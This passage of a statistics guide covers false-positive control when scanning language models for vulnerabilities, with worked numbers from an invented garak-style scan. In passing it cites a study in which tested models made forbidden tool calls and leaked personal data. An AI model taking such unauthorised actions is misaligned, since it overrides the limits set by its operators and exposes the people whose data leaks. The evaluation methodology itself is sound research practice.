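The correction is still useful because the best cutoff in the table depends on how many weaknesses the model has, which nobody knows in a real scan. If the model had none, the eight-hit rule would still list about 15 vulnerabilities, and readers of the report could not tell that list from a mostly correct one. A tester who cares more about missed weaknesses can accept more false alarms by running Benjamini-Hochberg with an FDR limit of 25%, and readers will still know the limit. In the invented scan, this sets the cutoff at nine hits and finds 27 real weaknesses and about five false ones. If the model had no weaknesses, at most a quarter of scans would report any.

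More data reduces both kinds of error. With 350 independent outputs per pair instead of 200, Bonferroni would find about 24 of the 30 weaknesses, twice as many as before, and still produce almost no false findings.

### Eleven strategies compared on small samples

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduces evalstats, a free Python package for analysing AI evaluations, and compares eleven ways of handling multiple tests. The simulations compared every pair among three to 20 models or prompts, all scored on the same items. The samples ranged from 15 to 1,000 items. Power was the chance of showing that the best model or prompt differed from every other one. The results for pass-or-fail scores include:

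| Procedure | False-alarm rate for the whole set | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman-Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

The procedures that control the FWER differ by less than two percentage points in power, except for Friedman-Nemenyi, an older method for comparing algorithms. Benjamini-Hochberg has the highest power and a low false-alarm rate, but that rate was measured in simulations with no real differences, where the FDR equals the FWER. Arawjo includes it only for reference because it does not control the FWER when some differences are real.

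Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items. This method resamples the data for all the tests together to estimate how extreme the largest chance result is likely to be. It can be unreliable with fewer than 30 items, and its false-alarm rate was 7.8% on real benchmark data with ten items. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure for these small samples and whenever any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome.

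Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons. If models A and B differ, model C cannot be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true, and the next cutoff is α instead of Holm's α/2. A scan that tests each pair against a tolerance has no such links, because a failure on one probe does not logically rule out anything about another. For such a scan, Shaffer's procedure is identical to Holm's.

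The exception for rare outcomes would apply to almost any safety scan. In the invented scan, 63% of the sound pairs have fewer than five hits in 200 outputs. Arawjo did not test scans of this kind, but under the same rule, a tester who wants to control the FWER would use Holm's procedure.

One of Arawjo's demonstrations shows how much sample size matters. It makes all 28 pairwise comparisons among eight prompts for sorting customer messages. The corrected analysis identified the worst prompt as worse in only 3% of repeated samples with 20 test messages, but in 97% with 80 messages.

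## What correlated probes do to these corrections

The results for the invented scan assume that each pair's hit count is independent of the other 299. In a real scan, when one pair has unusually many false hits, related pairs often do too. For a fixed cutoff, this correlation doesn't change the average number of false findings, but it makes some scans have many and others few. It can also weaken the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee.

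### Where the correlation comes from

Two sound pairs are correlated if one tends to have more hits than usual whenever the other does. Only correlation in chance results and detector errors matters here. The 30 real weaknesses in the invented scan all lie in five families, but this clustering doesn't count because it is a property of the model and would be the same in every rerun.

The most obvious source of correlation is several detectors scoring the same outputs, as in garak's GPT-2 example, where one unusually rude batch of answers would raise the numbers in several rows at once. Probes that reword a single attack are also correlated. If ten probes wrap the same 40 requests in different role-plays, a request that produces false hits in one probe will probably produce them in the others.

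Probes that share no prompts can still have correlated results because of the way the model refuses. If its refusals usually repeat the forbidden word, keyword detectors may flag them throughout the scan. Using a single judge has the same effect, because anything that misleads the judge can do so in every pair it scores.

Suppose the judge in the invented scan wrongly marks 1% of harmless outputs for half of all models and 3% for the other half, because the two groups phrase refusals differently. The eight-hit rule still gives about 34 false findings on average, as it did when half the pairs had a 1% rate and half had a 3% rate. But any one scan has either almost none or about 69, depending on the model.

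### Estimating correlation from scan logs

For two detectors that read the same outputs, the tester can calculate the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no data:

φ = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of outputs that each detector marks, and p_AB is the share that both mark. If each detector marks four of 200 outputs and three of those are marked by both, φ is 0.74. If there are several generations per prompt, the tester should instead correlate the two detectors' hit rates per prompt.

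Probes with different prompts have no outputs in common, so their hits cannot be matched output by output. If the prompts reword the same requests, the tester can match them by request and correlate the hit rates. If the requests differ too, the tester can repeat a control scan several times, with fresh harmless prompts each time, and see which probes' hit counts rise and fall together. Real weaknesses cannot distort a control scan, but they would distort a correlation calculated across many different models, because a model that is weak on one prompt injection probe is often weak on the next.

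A scan of 300 pairs has 44,850 correlations, far too many to estimate separately from a few reruns. The average is easier. If the pairs have similar variances,

variance of the total hit count / sum of the pairs' variances = 1 + (m − 1) × average correlation

where m is the number of pairs. The ratio is 1 for independent pairs and 10 for 300 pairs in blocks of ten exact copies. Twenty control runs give the ratio to within about a factor of two, which is enough to distinguish those cases.

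Reruns on one model cannot reveal the judge problem described above, because the judge's error rate for that model is the same in every run, whether it is 1% or 3%.

### Bonferroni and Holm under correlation

Bonferroni and Holm control the FWER under any correlation, because Boole's inequality holds for any set of events. Guarding against every correlation reduces their power. Suppose m tests form B blocks, and the tests within each block are perfect copies. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) point out in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* that Bonferroni then holds the FWER to about α × B/m instead of α. For 300 pairs in 30 blocks, a nominal 5% becomes about 0.5%.

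A tester who knew that the pairs were copies could divide 5% by 30 instead of 300. In the invented scan, that would lower the cutoff from 14 hits to 12, and the tester would find 19 of the 30 weaknesses instead of 12. But if the tester only guessed that the pairs were copies and they were actually independent, the 12-hit cutoff would give at least one false finding in 19% of scans.

### When Benjamini-Hochberg remains valid

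In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee from independent tests to tests with positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the true null hypotheses. *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control* (2008) gives a formal definition. Let D be any set of possible results that no one can leave by raising p-values, such as "at most five pairs have p-values below 0.01". PRDS requires that, for every true null hypothesis h,

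P(the results are in D, given that pₕ = u) never falls as u rises

In plain terms, learning that a sound pair looks cleaner must never make it less likely that the other pairs look clean too.

Positive dependence is fairly harmless because the FDR is the expected share of false entries in the list of findings. When a sound pair gets a small p-value by chance, other pairs tend to have small p-values too, so the list is longer and the false entry is a smaller share of it. With negative dependence, the list tends to be shorter when this happens, so the false entry is a larger share.

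Lei (2026) notes in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that Benjamini-Hochberg is valid for one-sided tests whose statistics follow a joint bell curve if the statistic for each true null hypothesis has a correlation of zero or more with every other statistic. A scan that tests rates against a tolerance uses one-sided tests, and the sources described above mostly produce positive correlations. But hit counts as low as four follow a bell curve only roughly, so this result supports using Benjamini-Hochberg for a scan but doesn't prove that it is valid there.

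Any negative correlation between one-sided tests violates PRDS, according to *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020). Detectors that look for opposite things can be negatively correlated. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested models that can use software tools, and two of their measures cannot both apply to the same output. Both measures require a forbidden tool call, but GAP applies when the model's text refused the request and revealed no personal data, and LEAK applies when the text revealed personal data. With a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), GPT-5.2 had a GAP rate of 21% and a LEAK rate of 46%, which implies a correlation of −0.48.

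Negative correlations are much weaker when hits are rare. Two detectors that each mark 2% of outputs but never mark the same one have a correlation of only −0.02. This violates PRDS, but the effect on the FDR is probably tiny.

Lei found a more harmful pattern, in which the true nulls are positively correlated with one another but negatively correlated with the real effects. For one-sided tests at a 5% level, the FDR can then reach at least 8.1%. A scan could show this pattern if refusals trigger false hits, because whenever the model happened to refuse more often, sound pairs would get more false hits and weak pairs fewer real failures. Lei chose the correlations and effect sizes to make Benjamini-Hochberg perform badly across a very large number of tests, so 8.1% does not predict the FDR of an ordinary scan.

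Two-sided tests check for a difference between two model versions in either direction, and any correlation between them violates PRDS. For about 20 years, statisticians still believed that Benjamini-Hochberg controlled the FDR for correlated two-sided tests with bell-curve statistics. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with an example in which the FDR exceeds 1.04% at a 1% level. Lei then showed that the FDR can reach at least 6.3% at a 5% level. These excesses are small compared with the effect of a wrong detector error rate, which raised the invented scan's false findings from 13 to 69.

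There are also limits on how much correlation can raise the FDR. *Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2018) bounds the FDR at a small multiple of the chosen level, whatever the relationship between true nulls and real effects. Lei explains that such a bound requires positive dependence among the true nulls. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) gives a bound for negatively dependent tests, also without a penalty that grows with the number of tests.

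### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved a limit that holds under any dependence at all:

FDR of Benjamini-Hochberg ≤ q × (m₀/m) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

Here q is the chosen level and m₀ is the number of true null hypotheses. The harmonic sum in the last brackets is about 6.28 for 300 tests. If the p-values are valid, running Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% on the invented scan therefore cannot give an FDR above 28%, however the tests are correlated.

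The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure divides q by the harmonic sum and then runs Benjamini-Hochberg at the resulting level. For 300 tests, this lowers a 5% level to 0.8% and keeps the FDR at or below 5% under any dependence between the tests.

| Procedure, at 5% | Hits needed | Real findings (of 30) | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 11 | 22 | 0.7 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 13 | 16 | 0.06 |
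| Bonferroni | 14 | 12 | 0.02 |

Under Benjamini-Yekutieli, pairs with 13 or more hits count as findings if there are at least nine of them, and there are about 16. Lowering the cutoff to 12 hits would require at least 30 pairs with 12 or more, but there are only about 19. With this guarantee, the scan reports about six fewer real findings than it would with Benjamini-Hochberg.

Benjamini-Yekutieli can be even stricter than Bonferroni, as *Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* notes. With 300 tests, its cutoff for the k-th smallest p-value is k/6.28 times Bonferroni's, so it is stricter when it yields six or fewer findings. For a model with only a few weaknesses, Bonferroni finds more of them and gives a stronger guarantee. The tester must choose between the two procedures before seeing the results.

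The harmonic sum is probably too pessimistic for most scans. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, point out that the distributions known to reach this limit are far from bell curves and that Benjamini-Hochberg rarely does so badly in practice. For correlations that fade with the distance between tests, they prove a new limit that does not grow with the number of tests. In their examples, which use a 5% level and assume every null hypothesis is true, the new limit is about 15 times the level. The harmonic sum for a scan of 300 pairs is only 6.28, so it gives the tighter limit there.

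If the correlations are mostly positive, Benjamini-Hochberg is a reasonable choice, and the tester can report the 28% limit as the worst case (or 31% in a real scan, where m₀ is unknown). Benjamini-Yekutieli makes sense when a scan contains many opposing detectors and the tester needs a 5% guarantee. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) describes another option, which allows any dependence without the harmonic sum.

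### False findings that arrive in tens

The number of false findings can vary widely between scans even when the FDR is controlled. For a model that is sound on all 300 pairs, the table compares independent pairs with 30 independent blocks of ten identical pairs. Without correction, each test has exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| | 300 independent pairs | 30 blocks of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
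| No correction: average false findings | 15 | 15 |
| No correction: standard deviation | 3.8 | 11.9 |
| No correction: chance of no false findings | Almost 0% | 21% |
| No correction: chance of 30 or more | 0.03% | 19% |
| Bonferroni: chance of at least one | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg: FDR | 5% | 5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg: average false findings | 0.06 | 0.55 |

With identical copies, uncorrected false findings come in groups of ten, so about a fifth of scans have none and another fifth have 30 or more.

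Benjamini-Hochberg treats the 30 blocks the same way as 30 single tests. The ten copies in a block move up the ranking together, and the cutoff at rank 10 out of 300 equals the cutoff at rank 1 out of 30, so the FDR stays at 5%. But when there are false findings, the report contains at least ten of them instead of, usually, one. A reader may take ten related findings as strong confirmation of a weakness when all ten come from the same chance result.

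The swings also occur when some weaknesses are real. Suppose the sound pairs within each family of the invented scan always get identical hit counts, while the weak pairs vary independently. With the 11-hit cutoff, the FDR is about 2%, and 93% of scans have no false findings. But about 6% have ten or more, and in those scans nearly a third of the listed findings are false.

Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, call this behaviour "bursty" and investigate which correlations cause it. They simulated a set of 22,283 tests 25,000 times under each of four correlation patterns, with a 10% limit on the FDR. In two patterns, the tests formed blocks of about 100 with a correlation of 0.5 or 0.05 inside each block, and the false share usually stayed close to its average. The third pattern, based on gene measurements from patients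 with muscular dystrophy, had three hidden factors that affected tests throughout the set, and the false share was occasionally far above 10%. The fourth pattern divided those correlations by ten and gave an intermediate result. The FDR stayed below 10% in all four cases.

The blocks did little harm partly because there were more than 200 of them, so chance variation between blocks mostly averaged out. In a scan with 30 families, less of it would. A judge that scores every pair, or a refusal habit that affects every probe, resembles the hidden factors, which Kluger and Owen found most harmful when real effects are rare. They suggest estimating such factors and removing them before running Benjamini-Hochberg. In a scan, the tester can remove much of the judge's effect by measuring the judge's false-positive rate on the model under test and using that rate in the null hypothesis.

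### Resampling when comparing two versions

Resampling methods estimate the effect of correlation from the data, so the tester does not have to know which pairs are related. The Westfall-Young procedure is easiest to follow for two versions of a model that have answered the same prompts:

1. Calculate a p-value for each probe-detector pair, testing whether the new version fails more often than the old one.
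2. Toss a coin for every prompt. On heads, swap the labels "old" and "new" on all the results for that prompt, including every generation and every detector's verdict. If several probes reword the same request, swap them together.
3. Recalculate all the p-values with the swapped labels and record the smallest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. For each pair, find the share of repetitions in which the smallest p-value was at or below the pair's original p-value. This share is the adjusted p-value, and the tester reports the pair if it is 0.05 or less.

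If the versions behave alike, the labels are arbitrary, so each repetition gives a result that chance could have produced. Swapping whole prompts preserves the correlation between detectors. If ten detectors always agree, their ten p-values stay equal after every swap, and together they have only one chance to produce the smallest p-value. The cutoff is therefore automatically as loose as it can be given the correlation.

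A step-down version sets aside the strongest pair once it is significant and repeats the comparison with the remaining pairs, much as Holm's procedure does. Romano-Wolf also works in steps, but it usually records the largest standardised difference instead of the smallest p-value.

The standard proof that Westfall-Young controls the FWER when some pairs really differ assumes subset pivotality. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) defines this as the requirement that the test statistics for any group of true nulls have the same joint distribution whether or not the other nulls are true. A real change in one pair therefore must not alter how chance affects the tests for unchanged pairs. Calculating each p-value only from its own pair's results helps meet this condition, but dividing every difference by an error estimate pooled across all pairs could violate it.

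Meinshausen and colleagues compared Westfall-Young with Holm's procedure in simulations of 100 to 10,000 strongly correlated tests. Westfall-Young had 20% to 250% more power, and the gains were largest with many tests and high correlations. In Arawjo's smaller simulations, the gain for pass-or-fail scores was only about one percentage point. Arawjo advises against Westfall-Young because it is slow and its error rate sometimes exceeded the 5% limit, reaching 6.9% with 50 items per comparison.

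A scan of one model has no labels to swap, because its null hypothesis compares the hit rate with a number, such as the detector's 2% false-positive rate, rather than with a second set of results. The tester could match each attack prompt with a harmless control prompt and swap those labels, but that works only if the detector makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of answer, and controls are often too easy.

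Romano-Wolf can also use a bootstrap, which needs no second model. The tester redraws prompts, calculates how far each pair's hit rate moves from its observed value, and records the largest standardised move. With about four hits per sound pair, these estimates are unreliable, and the hit rate of a pair with no hits never moves. For most scans of a single model, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg are safer.

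### Eighteen comparisons in a tool-call study

A correction for multiple tests does not account for dependence between the observations within each test. Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often six models avoided forbidden tool calls under three system prompts. One was neutral, one reminded the model to check that its actions were authorised, and one encouraged it to use tools. Comparing each pair of prompts for each model gave 18 tests. All 18 had p-values below 0.05, and 16 were below the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.05/18, or 0.0028. The other two compared the neutral and tool-encouraging prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.007) and Kimi K2.5 (p = 0.017).

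The Bonferroni correction remains valid even though the three comparisons for each model share data. But Cartagena and Teixeira ran every configuration three times and used a z-test that assumes all the answers are independent, which they acknowledge makes the standard errors too small. As a check, they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, about 84 answers for each model and system prompt, and repeated the selection with 100 random seeds. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons remained significant, including all six between the neutral and safety prompts. The three that lost significance had the smallest effects.

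The problem may be larger than three repeated runs alone would make it. Cartagena and Teixeira give the sample size as about 252 answers per model and system prompt, but their p-values match a sample of about 756. For DeepSeek V3.2, they report that the rate of avoiding forbidden calls rose from 21% to 50%, with a p-value of 7.5 × 10⁻³³. With 252 answers per prompt, the p-value would be about 10⁻¹¹. The larger sample includes three monitoring modes, so each request has nine answers instead of three. If the correlation among those nine answers were 0.5, the design effect would be 5. At the published rates, 13 comparisons would still pass the Bonferroni cutoff, the same number as in the check.

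Using fewer answers also reduces power, so the drop from 16 to 13 in that check does not prove that three results were false. The check also leaves some dependence, because the 84 requests are 42 scenarios in two wordings each. The z-test also ignores the pairing that arises because all three system prompts faced the same scenarios, which usually has the opposite effect and makes a test too strict. A permutation test that swaps the results of two system prompts for whole scenarios would account for the repeated answers, the two wordings and the pairing.

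## Testing in levels: risk category, probe, detector

A scan has a hierarchy, with detectors grouped under probes and probes under risk categories such as prompt injection. People who decide whether to release a model often want to know which categories have a problem before they look at which probes and detectors revealed it. In the invented scan, the 30 families of ten pairs can represent the categories.

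Running Benjamini-Hochberg on all 300 pairs at once, as before, limits false discoveries to 5% among the pairs, but not among the families that appear in the resulting list. The 22 or so real findings fall into only five families, while each false finding usually adds a new family that has no weakness. On average, only 3% of the findings are false, but about 10% of the listed families have no weakness. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Testing hypotheses on a tree* that the FDR depends on what counts as one discovery, so a limit for individual tests gives no similar limit for groups formed afterwards.

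### A two-level procedure

Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, worked out how to test families first and then the hypotheses inside them. Barber and Ramdas (2015), in *The p-filter*, describe a version that needs only the p-values:

1. For each family, sort its n p-values from smallest to largest and calculate the Simes p-value, which is the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × n/j for j = 1 to n. Here p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest p-value. The null hypothesis is that every pair in the family is sound.
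2. Run Benjamini-Hochberg at level q on the Simes p-values of all G families. Call the number of selected families R.
3. In each selected family, run Benjamini-Hochberg on the family's own p-values at level q × R/G.

A family's Simes p-value is the lowest level at which Benjamini-Hochberg would yield a finding in that family, so every selected family contains at least one finding if both steps use the same q.

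The table shows the six pairs with the most hits in one family of the invented scan. The other four pairs have six hits or fewer. If step 2 selects five of the 30 families at a q of 5%, the level in step 3 is 5% × 5/30, or 0.83%.

| Rank | Hits | p-value | p-value × 10/rank | Cutoff in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.0000034 | 0.00003 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.00006 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.00023 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
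| 4 | 12 | 0.00079 | 0.0020 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.0025 | 0.0051 | 0.0042 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.0050 |

The family's Simes p-value is 0.00003, so step 2 easily selects it, and step 3 reports the first five pairs.

Suppose that, in a sound family, one pair has 11 hits by chance and the others have seven or fewer each. The family's Simes p-value is 10 × 0.0025, or 0.025. The procedure drops the family because it would need a p-value of 0.01 or less (6 × 0.05/30) to be the sixth selected. The flat procedure, which ignores families, would report the pair.

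### Why the level shrinks in the second step

Testing the selected families at the full 5% would be too lenient, because the tester picked them for their small p-values. Benjamini and Bogomolov illustrate this with 100 families of ten tests in which every null hypothesis is true. A tester selects each family whose smallest p-value is below 0.05, then applies Bonferroni at 5% inside it. The tester selects 40% of the families, and on average 12% of these contain a false finding. With two tests per family, 51% of the selected families contain one.

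Multiplying the level by R/G removes the bias. When R of the G families are selected, each selected family counts for 1/R of the average error. The error rate inside a family is at most q × R/G, so each family contributes at most q/G, and all G families together contribute at most q. This argument assumes that the families are independent.

### Clustered and scattered weaknesses

The next table compares the two procedures at 5%, first with six weaknesses in each of five families and then with one in each of the 30 families. The counts are averages, calculated as if all outputs were independent.

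| Location of the 30 weaknesses | Procedure | Real findings | False findings | Sound families named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six in each of five families | Flat | 22 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Six in each of five families | Two-level | 22 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| One in each of 30 families | Flat | 22 | 0.7 | None exist |
| One in each of 30 families | Two-level | 22 | 1.3 | None exist |

When weaknesses are clustered, testing in levels finds as many of them as testing without levels and removes about two-thirds of the false findings. If neither a probe-detector pair nor the rest of its family has a real weakness, the other pairs add no evidence against it, so it takes 12 hits instead of 11 to flag that pair.

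Scattering the weaknesses evenly does not reduce power, because the flat and two-level procedures then have the same cutoff. If the flat procedure reports K pairs, its cutoff is K × 0.05/300. In the two-level procedure, a family with k findings has a cutoff of R × k × 0.05/300, where R is the number of selected families. When every selected family has the same number of findings, R × k equals K.

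Testing in levels has less power to detect an isolated weakness when the others cluster. Suppose 29 of 30 weaknesses almost fill three families and the 30th is the only one in its family. The flat procedure has a 74% chance of finding the isolated weakness, because the other findings relax its cutoff to 11 hits. Testing in levels selects only about four families, so the isolated weakness usually needs 13 hits and the chance drops to 54%. If the isolated weakness might be the serious one, such as a single probe that gets the model to leak credentials, the tester should test it separately.

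### What each error rate covers

The family-level guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of the selected families are entirely sound. A family with one real weakness and nine sound pairs counts as a correct selection.

For pairs, the guarantee covers the average share of false findings per selected family, with every family weighted equally. The expected value of this average is at most 5%, where the average counts as zero if no family is selected.

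This average can differ greatly from the false share in the pooled list. In an example by Benjamini and Bogomolov, 36 selected families have one correct finding each, and four have ten findings each, five of them false. The average share is 5%, but 20 of the 76 findings are false, or 26%. The average can also be higher than the pooled share. If 20 families have one correct and one false finding each, and 20 others have 18 correct findings each, the average is 25% and the pooled share is 5%. In the invented scan with scattered weaknesses, the two-level procedure raises the pooled share from about 3% to about 5%, and its guarantee does not rule out a higher share in another scan.

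The guarantee also does not apply to individual families. If a sound family is selected, all its findings are false. It would therefore be wrong to report that "at most 5% of the prompt injection findings are false", even if prompt injection is one of the selected families.

### Dependence and the choice of families

Pairs in one family often share prompts or detectors, which creates positive dependence between their p-values. The Simes p-value remains valid under this dependence. Bogomolov and colleagues prove that both guarantees hold even when the families are related, provided that all the scan's p-values are positively dependent and both steps use the same q.

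Ten identical pairs share one p-value, and their Simes p-value is the same, so there is no penalty for the copies. When six families are selected, a sound family of ten copies is about as likely to be among them as a sound family of ten independent pairs (0.7% compared with 0.8%). If the family of copies is selected, its ten false findings count as one false family, so family-level results are less prone to the bursts of false findings that correlated pairs cause in a flat list.

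Bogomolov and colleagues give a stricter version for dependence of any kind. With 30 families of ten pairs each, it multiplies each Simes p-value by 2.93 and divides the level for families by 4.0 and the level for pairs by 6.28. They consider this unnecessary for many types of dependence found in practice.

The tester must choose the families before seeing the results. In the first version of the invented scan, moving every lone pair with 11 hits from a sound family into a weak one would raise the false findings from 0.25 back to 0.7, because the real weaknesses there relax the cutoff. A tester could also hide a weakness by moving it from a weak family into a sound one. Regrouping is tempting because a single setting in garak selects the taxonomy that groups probes in its report.

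Each family of tests should match a unit on which readers will act. Benjamini and Bogomolov discuss a study of links between 448,293 genetic variants and 31,622 locations in the brain. The original researchers tested by location but presented variants as their findings, so Benjamini and Bogomolov recommend one family per variant. Likewise, a company that assigns repairs by risk category should group its tests by risk category rather than by detector.

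### Deeper trees and overlapping categories

A scan with several detectors per probe has three levels. Bogomolov and colleagues extend the procedure to any number of levels with TreeBH, which multiplies the target error rate by the share selected at each step. If the target is 5% and the tests select five of 30 categories, then two of the five probes in one of those categories, the detectors for each selected probe are tested at 5% × 5/30 × 2/5, or 0.33%.

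Yekutieli had earlier proposed a tree procedure that also tests a hypothesis only after rejecting its parent, but its guarantee holds only under strong independence assumptions. Yekutieli distinguishes three error rates: the FDR over all discoveries in the tree (in a scan, every reported category, probe and detector), over discoveries at one level (such as the categories), and over the most detailed discovery on each branch.

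Some probes don't fit into a tree. For example, a probe that hides a request for malware in a document tests both prompt injection and malware generation. Barber and Ramdas's p-filter handles this by using several groupings at once, such as one by attack technique and another by type of harm. Each pair belongs to exactly one group in each grouping.

The p-filter reports a pair only if its own p-value and the Simes p-value of each of its groups are below their thresholds. Each threshold starts at the chosen FDR limit, and the p-filter lowers the thresholds in turn until the estimated false share is within the limit for every grouping. For a grouping with G groups, a threshold of t and r reported groups, the estimate is G × t/r. Under positive dependence, the p-filter controls the FDR for pairs and for every grouping at the same time.

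With 5% limits on pairs and families, the p-filter gives nearly the same results as the two-level procedure for the clustered scan. For the scattered scan, it produces 0.7 false findings instead of 1.3, because it also controls the pooled FDR. It never reports more pairs than flat Benjamini-Hochberg with the same limit for pairs. A probe in two categories must pass in both, so a real malware weakness could go unreported if there is too little evidence in the prompt injection group.

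### Multilevel models and partial pooling

A multilevel Bayesian model also uses the families, but it changes the estimated rates instead of the cutoffs. For pair i in family j, with n outputs, a simple version is

hits ~ Binomial(n, pᵢⱼ)

log[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = μ + aⱼ + bᵢⱼ

aⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²_family), bᵢⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²_pair)

Here μ is the overall level, aⱼ is the family's departure from it, and bᵢⱼ is the pair's departure from its family. The tester also chooses prior distributions, which describe what values are plausible before the scan, for μ and the two spreads, σ_family and σ_pair. The software then estimates all these parameters together.

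The result is partial pooling, which pulls each rate towards its family's average. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, give a formula for the simpler case of bell-curve data:

pooled estimate = (y/s² + m/σ²) / (1/s² + 1/σ²)

where y is the pair's observed rate, s its sampling error, m the family average and σ the spread of true rates within the family.

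A pair with 11 hits in 200 outputs has a rate of 5.5% and a sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. In a family with an average of 2% and a spread of one point, the pair's pooled estimate is 3.0%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 4.6%. That interval includes the detector's 2% false-positive rate, so the hits don't count as evidence of a weakness. In a family with an average of 4.6% and a spread of 2.2 points, like the weak families in the invented scan, the estimate is 5.2%, with an interval from 2.7% to 7.7%. The same hits do count as evidence there because the whole interval is above the false-positive rate.

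Gelman and colleagues argue that a multilevel model usually makes a separate correction unnecessary. A classical correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens their intervals, whereas a multilevel model moves the estimates closer together when most of the differences look like noise. They simulated 1,000 experiments on exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects of coaching differed little between schools. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the experiments, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. Of the significant differences, 63% were in the right direction with ordinary tests, compared with 89% with the model.

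### How AI evaluators use these models

The UK AI Security Institute has built a software package for this approach. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) state in *HiBayES* that it needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because one model estimates all the parameters together. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. The simple average over all items is 78%, which is closer to the reasoning score because there are more reasoning items. The multilevel estimate is midway between the two domain scores. A simple average would be skewed in the same way in a safety scan where one category has far more prompts than the others.

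In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) applied a Bayesian model to four sets of garak probes. The model groups prompts with similar meanings, assumes one success rate for each group and gives every group equal weight. Treating all the prompts as independent overstated the effective number of samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The Bayesian model's errors in predicting held-out results were also 4% to 73% smaller.

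The estimates still depended on how prompts were grouped. For one ANSI escape probe on the small model Mamba-2.8B, the plain average success rate was 31%, the statistical model's estimate was 26%, and the estimate with hand-labelled groups was 20%. The statistical model's interval, 24% to 28%, excludes the hand-labelled result, so it did not cover the uncertainty about which prompts belong together.

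Other evaluators use related models for different purposes. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) applies one to jailbreak results to see whether a model's weaknesses vary with language, attack technique and type of harm. It counts any output rated above the lowest level of harm as a success. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested mixed models, a closely related method, on results from 22 language models. According to its *New Report*, mixed models often give more precise estimates than simple averages but need more assumptions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that when the amount of data changed, multilevel estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much as cluster-bootstrap estimates. It also notes that multilevel models remain rare in AI evaluation.

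These results are about the accuracy and stability of estimates, so they do not show how many false vulnerabilities a multilevel model would report in a scan of 300 pairs.

### Objections to relying on pooling

A scan has to decide which pairs to report, and pooling alone does not set an error rate for those decisions. *Providing Evidence for the Null Hypothesis in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a paper on Bayesian brain imaging, accepts that the multiple-testing problem does not arise if researchers publish all the probabilities without a cutoff. It adds that anyone who classifies results should control wrong decisions, although pooling already provides some of that control. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) favours pooling but concedes that pooling's false-positive rate cannot be set precisely in advance. Researchers can estimate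 the rate by simulation.

In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues use a decision rule that treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model tested on very few prompts has a wide interval, which may contain another model's interval even if their true rates differ a lot. The rule could therefore declare two models equivalent just because one had hardly been tested.

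Pooling also assumes that the tester has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect one pair in a family to fail more often than another. Ten rewordings of one attack may meet this assumption, but a search for product keys and a judge of political bias probably do not. Gelman and colleagues recommend adding known differences to the model but admit that this is difficult in complex cases.

Their argument is also weaker when many true effects are exactly zero. They doubt that this happens in social science but accept it for genetics, and a scan may be more like genetics, with many attacks that never work and a few that do. A bell curve describes such a mixture poorly and can hide isolated weaknesses. For example, in a family with an average of 2% and a spread of one percentage point, a pair with 13 hits has a pooled estimate of 3.1% and an interval from 1.4% to 4.8%, so the tester would probably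 miss it.

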